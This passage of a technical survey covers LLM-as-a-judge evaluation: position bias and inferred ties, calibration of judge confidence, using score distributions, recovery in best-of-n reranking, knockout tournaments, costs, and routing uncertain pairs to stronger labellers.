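When a prompt has no tie option, researchers sometimes infer a tie from verdicts that change with the order of the outputs. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with search results. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters compared passages that human assessors had graded for relevance to a query. The models' verdicts changed with the order on 24% to 45% of pairs. When the verdicts were consistent, they matched the human ordering 85% to 93% of the time.

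Position bias seems to explain most of the contradictions better than Yu and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the model treats the two passages as equally relevant. In their data, the model gave its verdict a probability above 0.95 in both orders on about 75% of the contradictory pairs. A judge with no position bias that rated the passages equal would give each verdict a probability near 0.5. Under the formula for position bias, probabilities above 0.95 in both orders imply a bias of at least 2.9, which would outweigh almost any difference in quality.

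*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates the causes by collecting four votes on each item, apparently from two prompt wordings, each in both orders. It calls a 2–2 split a "position tie" if the judge chose the same position all four times. Position ties made up 11.8% of results at temperature 1 and 27.2% at temperature 0. For one judge, a Gemma model, they accounted for 245 of the 250 even splits at temperature 0.

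The increase at temperature 0 makes sense. In the earlier example with d = 0.2 and a position bias of 0.5, randomness often overrides the bias, so the judge favours the same position in both orders on only about half of pairs. Without randomness, it would do so on every pair. A developer who infers ties from contradictions should therefore expect more ties at temperature 0, even though the outputs are no closer in quality.

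### Do ties mean that two systems are equal?

People also declare ties when they compare outputs, and rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that the two models are similarly good. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a tie counts as half a win. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.64, so a tie lowers its rating by 0.14 of the maximum step. But if the question was "What is the capital of France?", both models probably gave the same correct answer, and the tie gives almost no information about which is stronger.

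Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested the effect of leaving ratings unchanged after a draw. They used 106,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 24,000 from its search version and 30,000 from its image version, of which 30% to 40% were draws. The change made ratings slightly better at predicting later votes, including later draws. The relative improvement averaged 0.5% to 3.0% across four rating systems. With Bradley–Terry ratings on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Removing the same number of votes at random didn't help.

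Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the questions behind 3,000 of the votes for difficulty and subjectivity. A draw was 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two competing models' ratings was almost unrelated to the chance of a draw, except that the most unequal tenth of match-ups had 4% to 11% fewer draws.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found the opposite in Chatbot Arena votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, but 21.1% across the closest pairs. Tie rates fell as the winning margin grew (correlation −0.575). One study measures closeness by overall ratings and the other by the votes between two particular models. Their overall tie rates are also far apart, so they may not be counting the same votes as ties. Neither difference fully explains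 the disagreement, and whether ties indicate that two models are close remains open.

There is less evidence on whether automated judges recognise answers that are equally good. On the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, which includes questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the best judge in Malik and colleagues' main table scored 90.6 out of 100. It was a version of LMUnit built on Llama 3.1 70B. Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2. The reward model with the highest overall score, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2 on ties, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee that a model handles equal answers well. The subset is small, and later studies don't always use it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, excludes it because it doesn't fit that study's setting.

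### What the judge's confidence measures

A developer can ask the judge to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, ask it for the probability that A is better, or read the probability it assigned to the token "A" in its verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that stated confidence and token probabilities aren't interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

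Confidence is calibrated if verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates well if right verdicts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A judge that is right on 70% of pairs and reports 70% confidence on every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't discriminate at all, so it can't be used to choose which pairs to call ties. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If verdicts given with 98% confidence are right only 61% of the time, a developer with some trusted labels can replace 98% with 61%. Such rescaling can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

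*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compares stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs. The table groups the pairs by the judge's probability that A was better and shows how often A had the higher reference score. Another model probably supplied those scores, as in the rest of the study.

| Range | Stated probability (mean) | A better | Token probability (mean) | A better |
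|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages weight each row equally, but most token probabilities fell in the top and bottom rows, where the errors were about 0.3 and 0.4. So the typical error for a token probability was probably above 0.3.

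The judge's stated probability that A was better was informative only at the extremes. Between 0.2 and 0.8, A was better about half the time whatever number the judge gave, and a stated 0.69 corresponded to an actual rate of 0.46. With this judge, a developer would do better to treat every probability in that range as a tie than to read 0.7 as a moderate preference for A.

Landesberg suggests that token probabilities are extreme because the model has already settled on an answer by the time it writes "A" or "B", while asking for a probability makes it consider its uncertainty. The experiment doesn't test that explanation. Landesberg also collected ratings from 1 to 5 but gives no calibration figure for them. When the judge scored single answers and gave a 95% confidence interval for each score, only 74% of the intervals contained the reference score. The difference between the judge's top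 two scores had a correlation of just 0.06 with whether the judge was right.

Yu and colleagues found that confidence, measured by token probabilities, hardly differed between right and wrong verdicts, and concluded that it isn't a useful sign of reliability. It averaged between 97.4% and 98.9% on correct preferences and between 94.6% and 98.1% on incorrect ones. Token probabilities were also badly overconfident in Landesberg's data. Only Landesberg tested stated confidence, so the two studies' results don't conflict.

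Yu and colleagues' conclusion also goes a little further than their averages allow. Qwen's mean confidence on one dataset was 97.4% when it was right and 94.6% when it was wrong, so on average it gave the other answer about twice as much probability when it was wrong (5.4% against 2.6%). Averages this close to 100% can't show how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) measured how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones for judges that check single outputs. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For three Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, token probabilities scored between 0.32 and 0.49, so confidence tended to be higher on errors. They also found that token probabilities rise above 0.999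 when the judge has to answer in a structured format.

Their alternative estimates confidence from the judge's written reasoning. It checks whether the individual steps support the verdict, how clearly the claims favour one answer, and whether the judge's evidence appears in the source material, then combines these signals with a simple statistical model. AUROC was 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.56 to 0.70 for the Qwen models. The method needs no extra calls, but it does need claims to verify, so it may help much less when two sound answers differ slightly in usefulness.

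Research on tasks other than judging gives further reason to be careful with stated confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a study of models trained with reinforcement learning in which stated confidence was usually less reliable than token probabilities, the reverse of Landesberg's result.

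The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Landesberg asked how likely A was to be better, while many prompts ask the model how confident it is in its own verdict. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tests several such wordings and uses linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate uncertainty from a model's internal activations. Until someone repeats Landesberg's comparison with more pairs and human labels, it's safer to check stated probabilities on one's own data than to assume they are calibrated.

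### Using the whole distribution of scores

Token probabilities can help separate close answers even if the probability of the chosen verdict is a poor measure of confidence. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 9 assigns some probability to every score, but normally outputs only the most likely one. Suppose it gives answer A a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and answer B a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. The mean scores are 7.45 for A and 6.55 for B, which favour A.

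*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tests this with GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The mean was more accurate than the most likely value in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% when the judge scored answers one at a time without explaining its reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

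Nearly all of this improvement came from ties. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, but the mean of the score distribution still picked the better answer on 72% and 69% of those ties. Since the benchmark counts a tie as half right, breaking GPT-4o's ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points, and breaking Llama's should add about 6.7. The actual gains were 4.0 and 7.1 points.

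Using the mean avoided ties better than using a finer scale did. When the judges scored answers from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more often than on the coarser scale, and Llama's still tied on 24%.

Even so, a developer shouldn't treat these recovered preferences as certain. One common measure of a probability forecast is its squared error. On pairs where the judge is right 72% of the time, calling everything a tie (a probability of 0.5) gives an average error of 0.25. Naming a winner with complete certainty gets more pairs right but has a worse error, 0.28. Stating a probability of 0.72 for its choice gives 0.20. A weak preference is therefore a sensible label for such a pair, if whoever uses the labels can accept one.

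Asking the judge to reason first can remove much of the useful spread in its scores. When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before scoring, the standard deviation of its scores on RewardBench fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. When it compared two answers directly, the explanation almost eliminated the spread. When the mean score was used, with answers scored separately or jointly, the judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. But for direct comparisons, the smaller models generally needed it. Reasoning models always reason before they answer, so their distributions may also have little spread, but this study didn't include any.

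In direct comparisons, a developer can also use the distribution by averaging the probabilities from the two orders instead of the verdicts. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, the average is 0.5, so two overconfident verdicts become a tie. If the second probability is 0.30, the verdicts still contradict each other, but the average of 0.625 keeps a mild preference for A. Averaging the probabilities raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.9% to 74.2% when it wrote an explanation first. GPT-4o gained less than one percentage point, with or without an explanation.

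## Does reranking with a strong model pick the best output, and at what cost?

In best-of-n selection, the judge has to rank several answers to the same question. A judge that can tell strong answers from weak ones across a dataset can still fail at this, because much of the variation in answer quality comes from some questions being harder than others.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives an example with four answers whose qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the application has to pick at random, and the expected quality is their average, about 0.74. The same judge may give lower scores to every answer to a harder question. Its scores will then correlate well with quality overall, even though they don't help choose between answers to the same question.

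### Recovery and within-prompt correlation

Recovery is the share of the possible gain that a judge's choices achieve:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

Each quality is an average over many prompts. In the example above, the judge that ties all four answers has a recovery of zero. If it could rule out the worst answer but still tied the other three, the expected quality would be 0.763 and recovery 13%. A judge that always picked the second-best answer, with a quality of 0.70, would have a recovery of −27%, because 0.70 is below the average of the four.

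Within-prompt correlation shows whether the judge can rank answers to the same question. It is the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores after subtracting each prompt's average from both. In Landesberg's main data, 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts and 19% was between answers to the same prompt. A judge that gave all four answers to each prompt their average reference score would therefore have a correlation of 0.9 with the reference (the square root of 0.81), even though its picks would be random.

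In a simple model where the qualities of the answers to a prompt and the judge's scores both follow a bell curve, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation r. An answer's expected quality is then r times its score, with both measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average. The highest-scoring answer is therefore on average r times as far above the prompt's average quality as the best answer is, however many answers there are.

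Rescaling a judge's scores can't improve its picks if the order stays the same. When Landesberg applied a correction of this kind to five judges, their overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

### How much do judges recover?

Landesberg's main judge, probably the small GPT-4.1-nano (as explained earlier), had a correlation of 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts, and it tied 67% of pairs. Its recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%), and it picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. A rough calculation from the paper's other figures gives average quality of 0.76 for random picks, 0.78 for the judge's picks and 0.85 for perfect picks.

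Recovery varied widely among the five judges that Landesberg compared on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The simple model predicts recovery to within about 6 points for all five judges and for the main one. Within-prompt correlation therefore seems to predict fairly well how useful a judge will be for selection, at least on data like these. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The table behind that advice seems to overestimate recovery at low correlations. It gives 25% recovery at a correlation of 0.17, but the main judge recovered only 21% at a correlation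 of 0.27.

The answers in this study came from models of different sizes or with different instructions, but applications usually draw all their samples from one model. Landesberg tested this case with four samples from Llama 3.3 70B for each of 24 prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 for the reference scores. Recovery was 2.2%, but 24 prompts are far too few to measure it. If the uncertainty scales with sample size as usual, the interval would be about 30 points either way. The within-prompt correlation of 0.29 would predict a recovery of 29%, which falls within that interval.

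Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, provide much better evidence on samples from one model. They collected ten answers from the same model to each question in eight datasets covering maths, code and instruction following. One was the greedy answer, which the model produces by choosing its most likely word at every step, and the other nine were random samples. They then had ten specialised judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters pick an answer.

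The best judge, Skywork-Critic 70B, closed 17.7% of the gap between the greedy answer and perfect selection. The best reward model closed 11.3%, and four of the ten judges did worse than the greedy answer. Random choice scored −19.3% on this scale because random samples were worse than greedy ones on average. Converted roughly to recovery, the best judge achieved about 31% and the greedy answer about 16%, so a developer could get about half of the best judge's benefit by using the greedy answer without a judge.

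The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic closed 3.9% of the gap, although it scored only about 4 points lower than the larger version on the RewardBench test. Zhou and colleagues think this is because RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often pick the better one by its style. None of their judges reliably improved code. They didn't test any frontier models, which would probably do better.

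Accuracy on pairs also overstates how often a judge will find the best of a larger set. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, found that accuracy dropped when the judge had to pick the verified output from several candidates instead of two. Some drop is unavoidable. If a judge is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will prefer the best of four answers to all three others only 51% of the time.

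### Scoring answers separately or comparing them

In Landesberg's data, when there were only two answers to choose between, comparing them directly worked much better than scoring each separately. On the 7,000 pairs described earlier, recovery rose from 21.1% with pointwise scores to 61.2% with pairwise comparisons. The easy pairs in that sample inflate both figures, but most of the improvement came from breaking ties.

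*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) shows why pointwise ties are so common. In a public sample from the same line of work, GPT-4.1-nano scored 61% of 480 answers at exactly 0.85. It tied 12 of 14 pairs whose answers came from the same model under the same settings, but only 2 of 20 pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad. A finer scale would not fix this, because the number of levels matters less than how few of them the judge uses. In a simulation by Landesberg, replacing a continuous scale with a 20-level scale lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

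It's less clear that direct comparison helps with four answers. Landesberg ranked the answers to 3,741 prompts by combining pairwise verdicts and reports 51.3% recovery, against 20.7% for pointwise scores. The paper lists six calls per prompt for this method, but there were only about two comparisons for each. Under the bell-curve model, even a perfect judge would recover only about 55% from one or two random comparisons among four answers. This judge was right on about 81% of its non-tied verdicts, so the sampled pairs must have been unusually informative.

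The result reversed when the judge compared every pair. The last column shows the results when Landesberg used only four of the six comparisons.

| Judge | Prompts | Four separate scores | All six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Landesberg's explanation is that comparisons help only if they are accurate enough for the task and the budget. The experiment doesn't test this, and there are other likely causes.

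The samples are small. Scaling the main study's confidence interval gives about ±16 points for 100 prompts and ±25 points for 40 prompts. The interval for the difference between two methods would be narrower because both used the same prompts, but chance could still account for much of the difference. GPT-4.1-mini's separate scores recovered 43.6% in the 500-prompt test but only 26.2% here. Dropping two comparisons also improved the result for both judges, which is odd.

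Position bias may also have affected the results. With six calls for six pairs, the judge compared each pair in only one order, and the paper doesn't report whether that order was random. If the answers always appeared in numerical order, answer 1 would have come first in all three of its comparisons and answer 4 in none, so a bias towards one position would have affected the same answers every time.

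For GPT-5, the reference scores may have favoured separate scoring. GPT-5 probably produced them by scoring each answer alone, so using it as a pointwise judge nearly repeats that procedure. GPT-5 also had less to gain from comparisons, since its separate scores already recovered about 80%.

So the reversal is only weak evidence that pairwise judging is worse for four answers, but it does mean a developer shouldn't assume the large gain from best-of-2 will carry over to a bigger set.

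There is stronger evidence that comparing answers side by side can amplify a judge's biases. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer doesn't follow the instruction. GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer on 78.1% of pairs when it scored the answers separately and 68.0% when it compared them. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 48.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 87.8% to 85.9%, or about six pairs. This fits the earlier finding by Tripathi and colleagues that distractor features flip pairwise verdicts more often than pointwise ones.

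Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 explanations correctly described the weakness of the worse answer, which the judge had still chosen. This finding led to a hybrid method, in which the judge analyses each answer alone and then uses those analyses to compare the two. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose to 78.1%, the same as when it scored each answer separately. For n answers, the method adds n analyses, because the judge can reuse each one in every comparison.

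Comparison did better on ordinary MT-Bench pairs in the same study, where GPT-4o agreed with human votes 69.4% of the time when it compared answers and 52.3% when it scored them separately. Part of this gap comes from how the study calculated scores. On MT-Bench it used whole-number scores, which often tie, whereas on LLMBar it averaged over the judge's token probabilities, which rarely produces a tie.

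Whether it is better to compare answers directly or score them separately seems to depend on the judge's strength, at least when both methods use averaged probabilities. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench by comparing answers and 88.0% by scoring them separately. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% against 76.8% for its best pairwise method. For a small judge, separate scoring with averaged probabilities is therefore probably the better choice, and the averaging takes no extra calls.

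Scoring each output separately, if done well, can pick better outputs than comparing them, even with a strong judge. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that scoring proofs with a grader given rich context selected better ones than comparing all pairs or running a knockout tournament, for every number of candidates tested.

### Knockouts and lists

A knockout tournament takes fewer comparisons than judging every pair. The judge compares answers two at a time, the winners advance to the next round, and the last answer left is selected. For sixteen answers, this takes 15 comparisons instead of 120.

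Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested knockout tournaments among eight answers. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the winner was picked at random if the two verdicts disagreed. The table gives results for answers from GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers on two maths contests (AIME and HMMT) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The chess column shows the average value, in pawns, that a chess engine gave the suggested moves.

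| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 1.87 |
| Reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 1.67 |
| Knockout, one general question | 66.7 | 28.0 | 10.3 | 1.31 |
| Knockout, general question asked five times | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 1.52 |
| Five aspects, each answer approved or rejected alone | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 1.86 |
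| Knockout, vote on five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 1.98 |

The knockout worked badly when the judge was simply asked which solution was better. Across two generators and five tasks, it did worse than taking the most common answer in six of ten cases. On chess, it scored 1.31, below the 1.38 for a single sample from GPT-5.2, so the judge's choices were no better than random.

Splitting the question into aspects, such as logical soundness and factual accuracy, helped much more than asking the general question five times. Guan and Du suggest that five answers to the same question tend to repeat the same error, while different questions produce different errors. However, the judge achieved most of the improvement on the maths contests by checking the aspects of each answer on its own, without the knockout. On HMMT, which had only 93 problems, the knockout added 3.2 points, with a 95% interval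 from −1.1 to 8.6. Guan and Du also designed the method they tested, and nobody else seems to have replicated their results yet.

The tournament format made little difference. Eliminating answers after two losses instead of one raised accuracy on a test of legal chess moves from 70.0% to 72.3%, but lowered the score for good moves from 1.98 to 1.91. Five random brackets gave AIME scores between 80.7% and 84.0%. The winner could depend on the bracket if preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but 89% to 98% of groups of three answers had no cycle.

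Showing each pair in both orders mattered more. When GPT-5-mini compared answers from GPT-5.2, it chose the one shown first only 32% to 36% of the time, depending on the task, so a knockout that showed each pair in only one order would have decided many close matches by position.

A knockout would also be risky if only one answer were correct. On HMMT, the vote favoured the correct answer in 82.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. A lone correct answer among 16 has to win four matches, so at that rate it would win the knockout 47% of the time. But the method failed to pick an available correct answer on only 1.1% of the problems, which suggests that most solvable problems had several correct answers among the 16. On another 57%, none of the 16 answers was correct, so no judge could have picked a correct one.

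Listwise judging, which shows all the answers in one prompt, would need even fewer calls, but there is little evidence on how well it works. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no existing judge supported ranking many answers at once. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that averaging over the judge's probabilities also beats taking its most likely output with listwise judging. Neither study compares a listwise prompt with a knockout on equal terms. Position bias would also be harder to cancel, because four answers have 24 possible orders.

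### Longer reasoning and repeated scores

Longer reasoning doesn't always improve selection. In a test on 300 prompts, Landesberg asked a judge to think step by step before giving its score. The judge's output rose from 6 tokens to 287, and its accuracy fell from 39% to 35%. The drop is only about 12 prompts, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the extra tokens helped.

o3-mini's gains on JudgeBench point the other way, so reasoning is probably worth paying for when some answers contain errors that a judge can find by checking. In *Time to REFLECT*, which multiplied token counts by each model's API prices, costlier judge settings were usually more accurate. Judging an agent's whole working process was poorer value than judging its result, because the long records cost more to read and were harder to judge.

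Scoring each answer several times and averaging the scores is another way to break ties. Landesberg found that, on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, and scoring four answers took 20 calls instead of 4.

An adaptive version got most of this small gain with fewer calls. It scores every answer once and stops if the top answer leads by at least 0.10. Otherwise, it rescores the top two, up to three scores each. In a simulation on the same data, it reached 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt.

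### Reranking or more samples?

As the number of answers increases, the number of calls grows at very different rates for different methods. The table also gives each method's rough cost as a percentage of the cost of generating the answers. These estimates assume a 100-token question, 100 tokens of judging instructions and 500-token answers. They also assume that the judge and the generator have the same prices, and that an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The last column adds 300 tokens of written reasoning to every judgement.

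| Answers | Method | Calls | Cost, verdict only | Cost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Separate scores | 4 | 27% | 85% |
| 4 | Knockout, both orders | 6 | 69% | 156% |
| 4 | All pairs, both orders | 12 | 138% | 312% |
| 16 | Separate scores | 16 | 27% | 85% |
| 16 | Knockout, both orders | 30 | 87% | 195% |
| 16 | All pairs, both orders | 240 | 692% | 1,558% |

Scoring answers separately is cheap compared with generating them because reading an answer costs much less than writing one. But if the judge costs ten times as much per token as the generator, every percentage in the table is ten times higher, and reranking costs more than generating the answers, even with separate scores. Voting on five aspects also multiplies the calls, so Guan and Du's method needs 70 judgements to choose among eight answers. They note that it can use about four times as many input tokens as scoring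 the same aspects separately. It is also slower, because each round has to wait for the previous one.

Real token counts show a similar difference between the formats. In Landesberg's best-of-4 test, GPT-4.1-mini used about 500 tokens per separate score and 800 per comparison. Comparing all six pairs, each in one order only, therefore took 2.4 times as many tokens as scoring the four answers. The version with four comparisons is supposed to match the token budget of separate scoring, but at these averages it would use about 60% more.

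Reranking can still be cheap. At the prices Zhao and colleagues report for GPT-5.5, 1,000 single comparisons of short answers would cost about $3.60. If each pair is compared in both orders, comparing all pairs of four answers costs about 4 cents per question. For 16 answers, a knockout costs about 11 cents and comparing all pairs costs about 86 cents. A few cents per question may be negligible for a legal summary but far too expensive for a free chatbot.

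A cheaper judge can save money but lose most of the gain. In another of Landesberg's tests, GPT-5-mini, at a seventh of GPT-5.2's price, recovered 52% of the gain as measured by GPT-5.2's own scores. GPT-4.1-nano, at a thirty-fifth of the price, recovered 2%.

Buying more samples doesn't make up for a weak judge, because somebody still has to choose among them. Under the bell-curve model, the best of 4 answers is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for its prompt, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. Multiplying by the within-prompt correlation gives the expected gain from selection:

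| Judge's within-prompt correlation | Gain with 4 answers | Gain with 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.24 |

Choosing among 4 answers with the better judge improves the output more than choosing among 16 with the weaker one. The weaker judge would need about 160 answers to match that improvement. The quality of real answers doesn't follow a bell curve exactly, and a judge's errors may do more damage as the number of candidates grows, so the true number could be higher. But the calculation suggests that a developer who already samples a handful of answers should usually spend extra money on a better judge.

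More samples are a better use of money when the application can check answers without a judge, for example by running tests on code. If the task has a short final answer, taking the most common one also adds no cost once the samples exist. This beat the general-question knockout on most tasks in Guan and Du's tests, so it's a sensible baseline to try before reranking.

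## When is it worth sending uncertain pairs to a stronger labeller?

Paying a strong judge for every comparison is wasteful if a cheap labeller already gets most of them right. Routing keeps the cheap labeller for most pairs and sends only the uncertain ones to a stronger model or a person. The value of sending an item depends on two quantities, which Landesberg multiplies together in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*:

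expected gain = chance that the cheap labeller is wrong × quality lost when it is wrong

This assumes the stronger labeller is always right. A real one corrects only some of the errors, and it may correct very few on close pairs. On the two coffee stain answers, where d = 0.2, the cheap labeller is right 55% of the time. A labeller with half as much noise has a d of 0.4 and is right 60% of the time, so it takes 20 calls to gain one correct label, and the better answer is better by only a line of advice. In the train pair, one answer has the wrong arrival time. A cheap labeller that misses the error is right 50% of the time, while a strong one might be right 95% of the time. It then takes about two calls to gain one correct label, and each of those labels picks the correct answer over the wrong one. A good router would send the train pair to the stronger labeller and leave the coffee stain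 pair with the cheap one, although the cheap labeller is almost equally unsure about both.

### Routing on unfamiliarity

Xu and colleagues designed their router for training runs, in which a reward model has to compare many thousands of pairs and a slow judge would delay training. Their faster labeller is a preference model, which reads both answers together and estimates the difference between them. They built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on 6,766 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference.

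The model's last layer turns each pair into a list of 4,096 numbers, φ, and calculates the estimated difference, g, from that list. After training, one more pass over the training pairs produces a matrix, Σ, that records which kinds of pair the training data covered well. The uncertainty of a new pair is:

u = √(1 + 10 φᵀΣφ)

If the training data included many similar pairs, φᵀΣφ is small and u is close to 1. For an unusual pair, u is larger. Pairs with u above a threshold, such as 1.30, are sent to DeepSeek-R1. The small model labels the rest, and its g is divided by u so that less familiar pairs get weaker preferences.

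The decision doesn't depend on the size of g. A pair with g = 2 and u = 1.5 goes to the judge even though the small model's output strongly favours one answer. A pair with g = 0.1 and u = 1.1 stays with the small model, because the training data covered that kind of pair and the output still favours neither answer by much. Xu and colleagues chose this rule because a small g may reflect a real split in human preferences (irreducible uncertainty), which a stronger judge can't remove.

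They also avoided an ordinary reward model, which scores one answer at a time, because several copies of such a model can give very different scores to the same answer and still agree on every preference. Disagreement among the scores therefore doesn't reliably show that the models lack knowledge. A preference model avoids this by estimating the difference between two answers directly.

### What the router gained

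The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench when DeepSeek-R1 judged either the most uncertain pairs or the same number of random ones. The last column estimates how many more verdicts were correct for each additional 100 uncertain pairs it judged. This estimate is rough because the published averages weight every subject equally, regardless of how many pairs it has.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent | Most uncertain sent | Random sent | Correct verdicts gained per further 100 uncertain pairs |
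|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | – |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 33 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 31 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 30 |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 11 |
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | – |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 21 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 9 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 5 |
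| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1 |

On RM-Bench, 44% of the calls gave 69% of the gain from judging every pair. The small model already did well on RewardBench, so there was less to gain and the gain per call fell quickly. Past the first 42.5% of pairs, each further correct verdict took about 80 calls, compared with about 5 at the start. A developer with a few hundred labelled pairs can make the same calculation and stop where a corrected label is no longer worth the calls it takes.

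Uncertain pairs also take the judge longer. On RM-Bench, the run took 518 seconds without the judge and 5,642 seconds when it judged every pair. Sending 44.1% of pairs took 3,007 seconds when they were the most uncertain ones and 2,615 when they were chosen at random. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of calls therefore slightly favours uncertainty routing. On RewardBench, they can be compared at nearly equal time. Sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. Uncertainty routing was still more accurate, but by 1.5 points instead of the 2.4 at equal numbers of calls. These times depend on a remote service that accepted 200 requests a minute, so they will differ on other systems.

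Much of the router's advantage may come from recognising unfamiliar subjects rather than difficult pairs within a subject. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, the small model scored 91.2% and DeepSeek-R1 92.0%, so there was almost nothing to gain. Routing 44.1% of all pairs raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.5% in maths and from 54.2% to 78.3% in code, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% in chat. If a developer instead sent a random two thirds of the maths, code and chat pairs and no safety pairs, the same figures imply an average of about 81%, almost as good as the router's 81.9%. This rule would also use about the same number of calls if safety pairs make up a third of the benchmark. So a developer who can tell the subject from the prompt may not need an uncertainty estimate.

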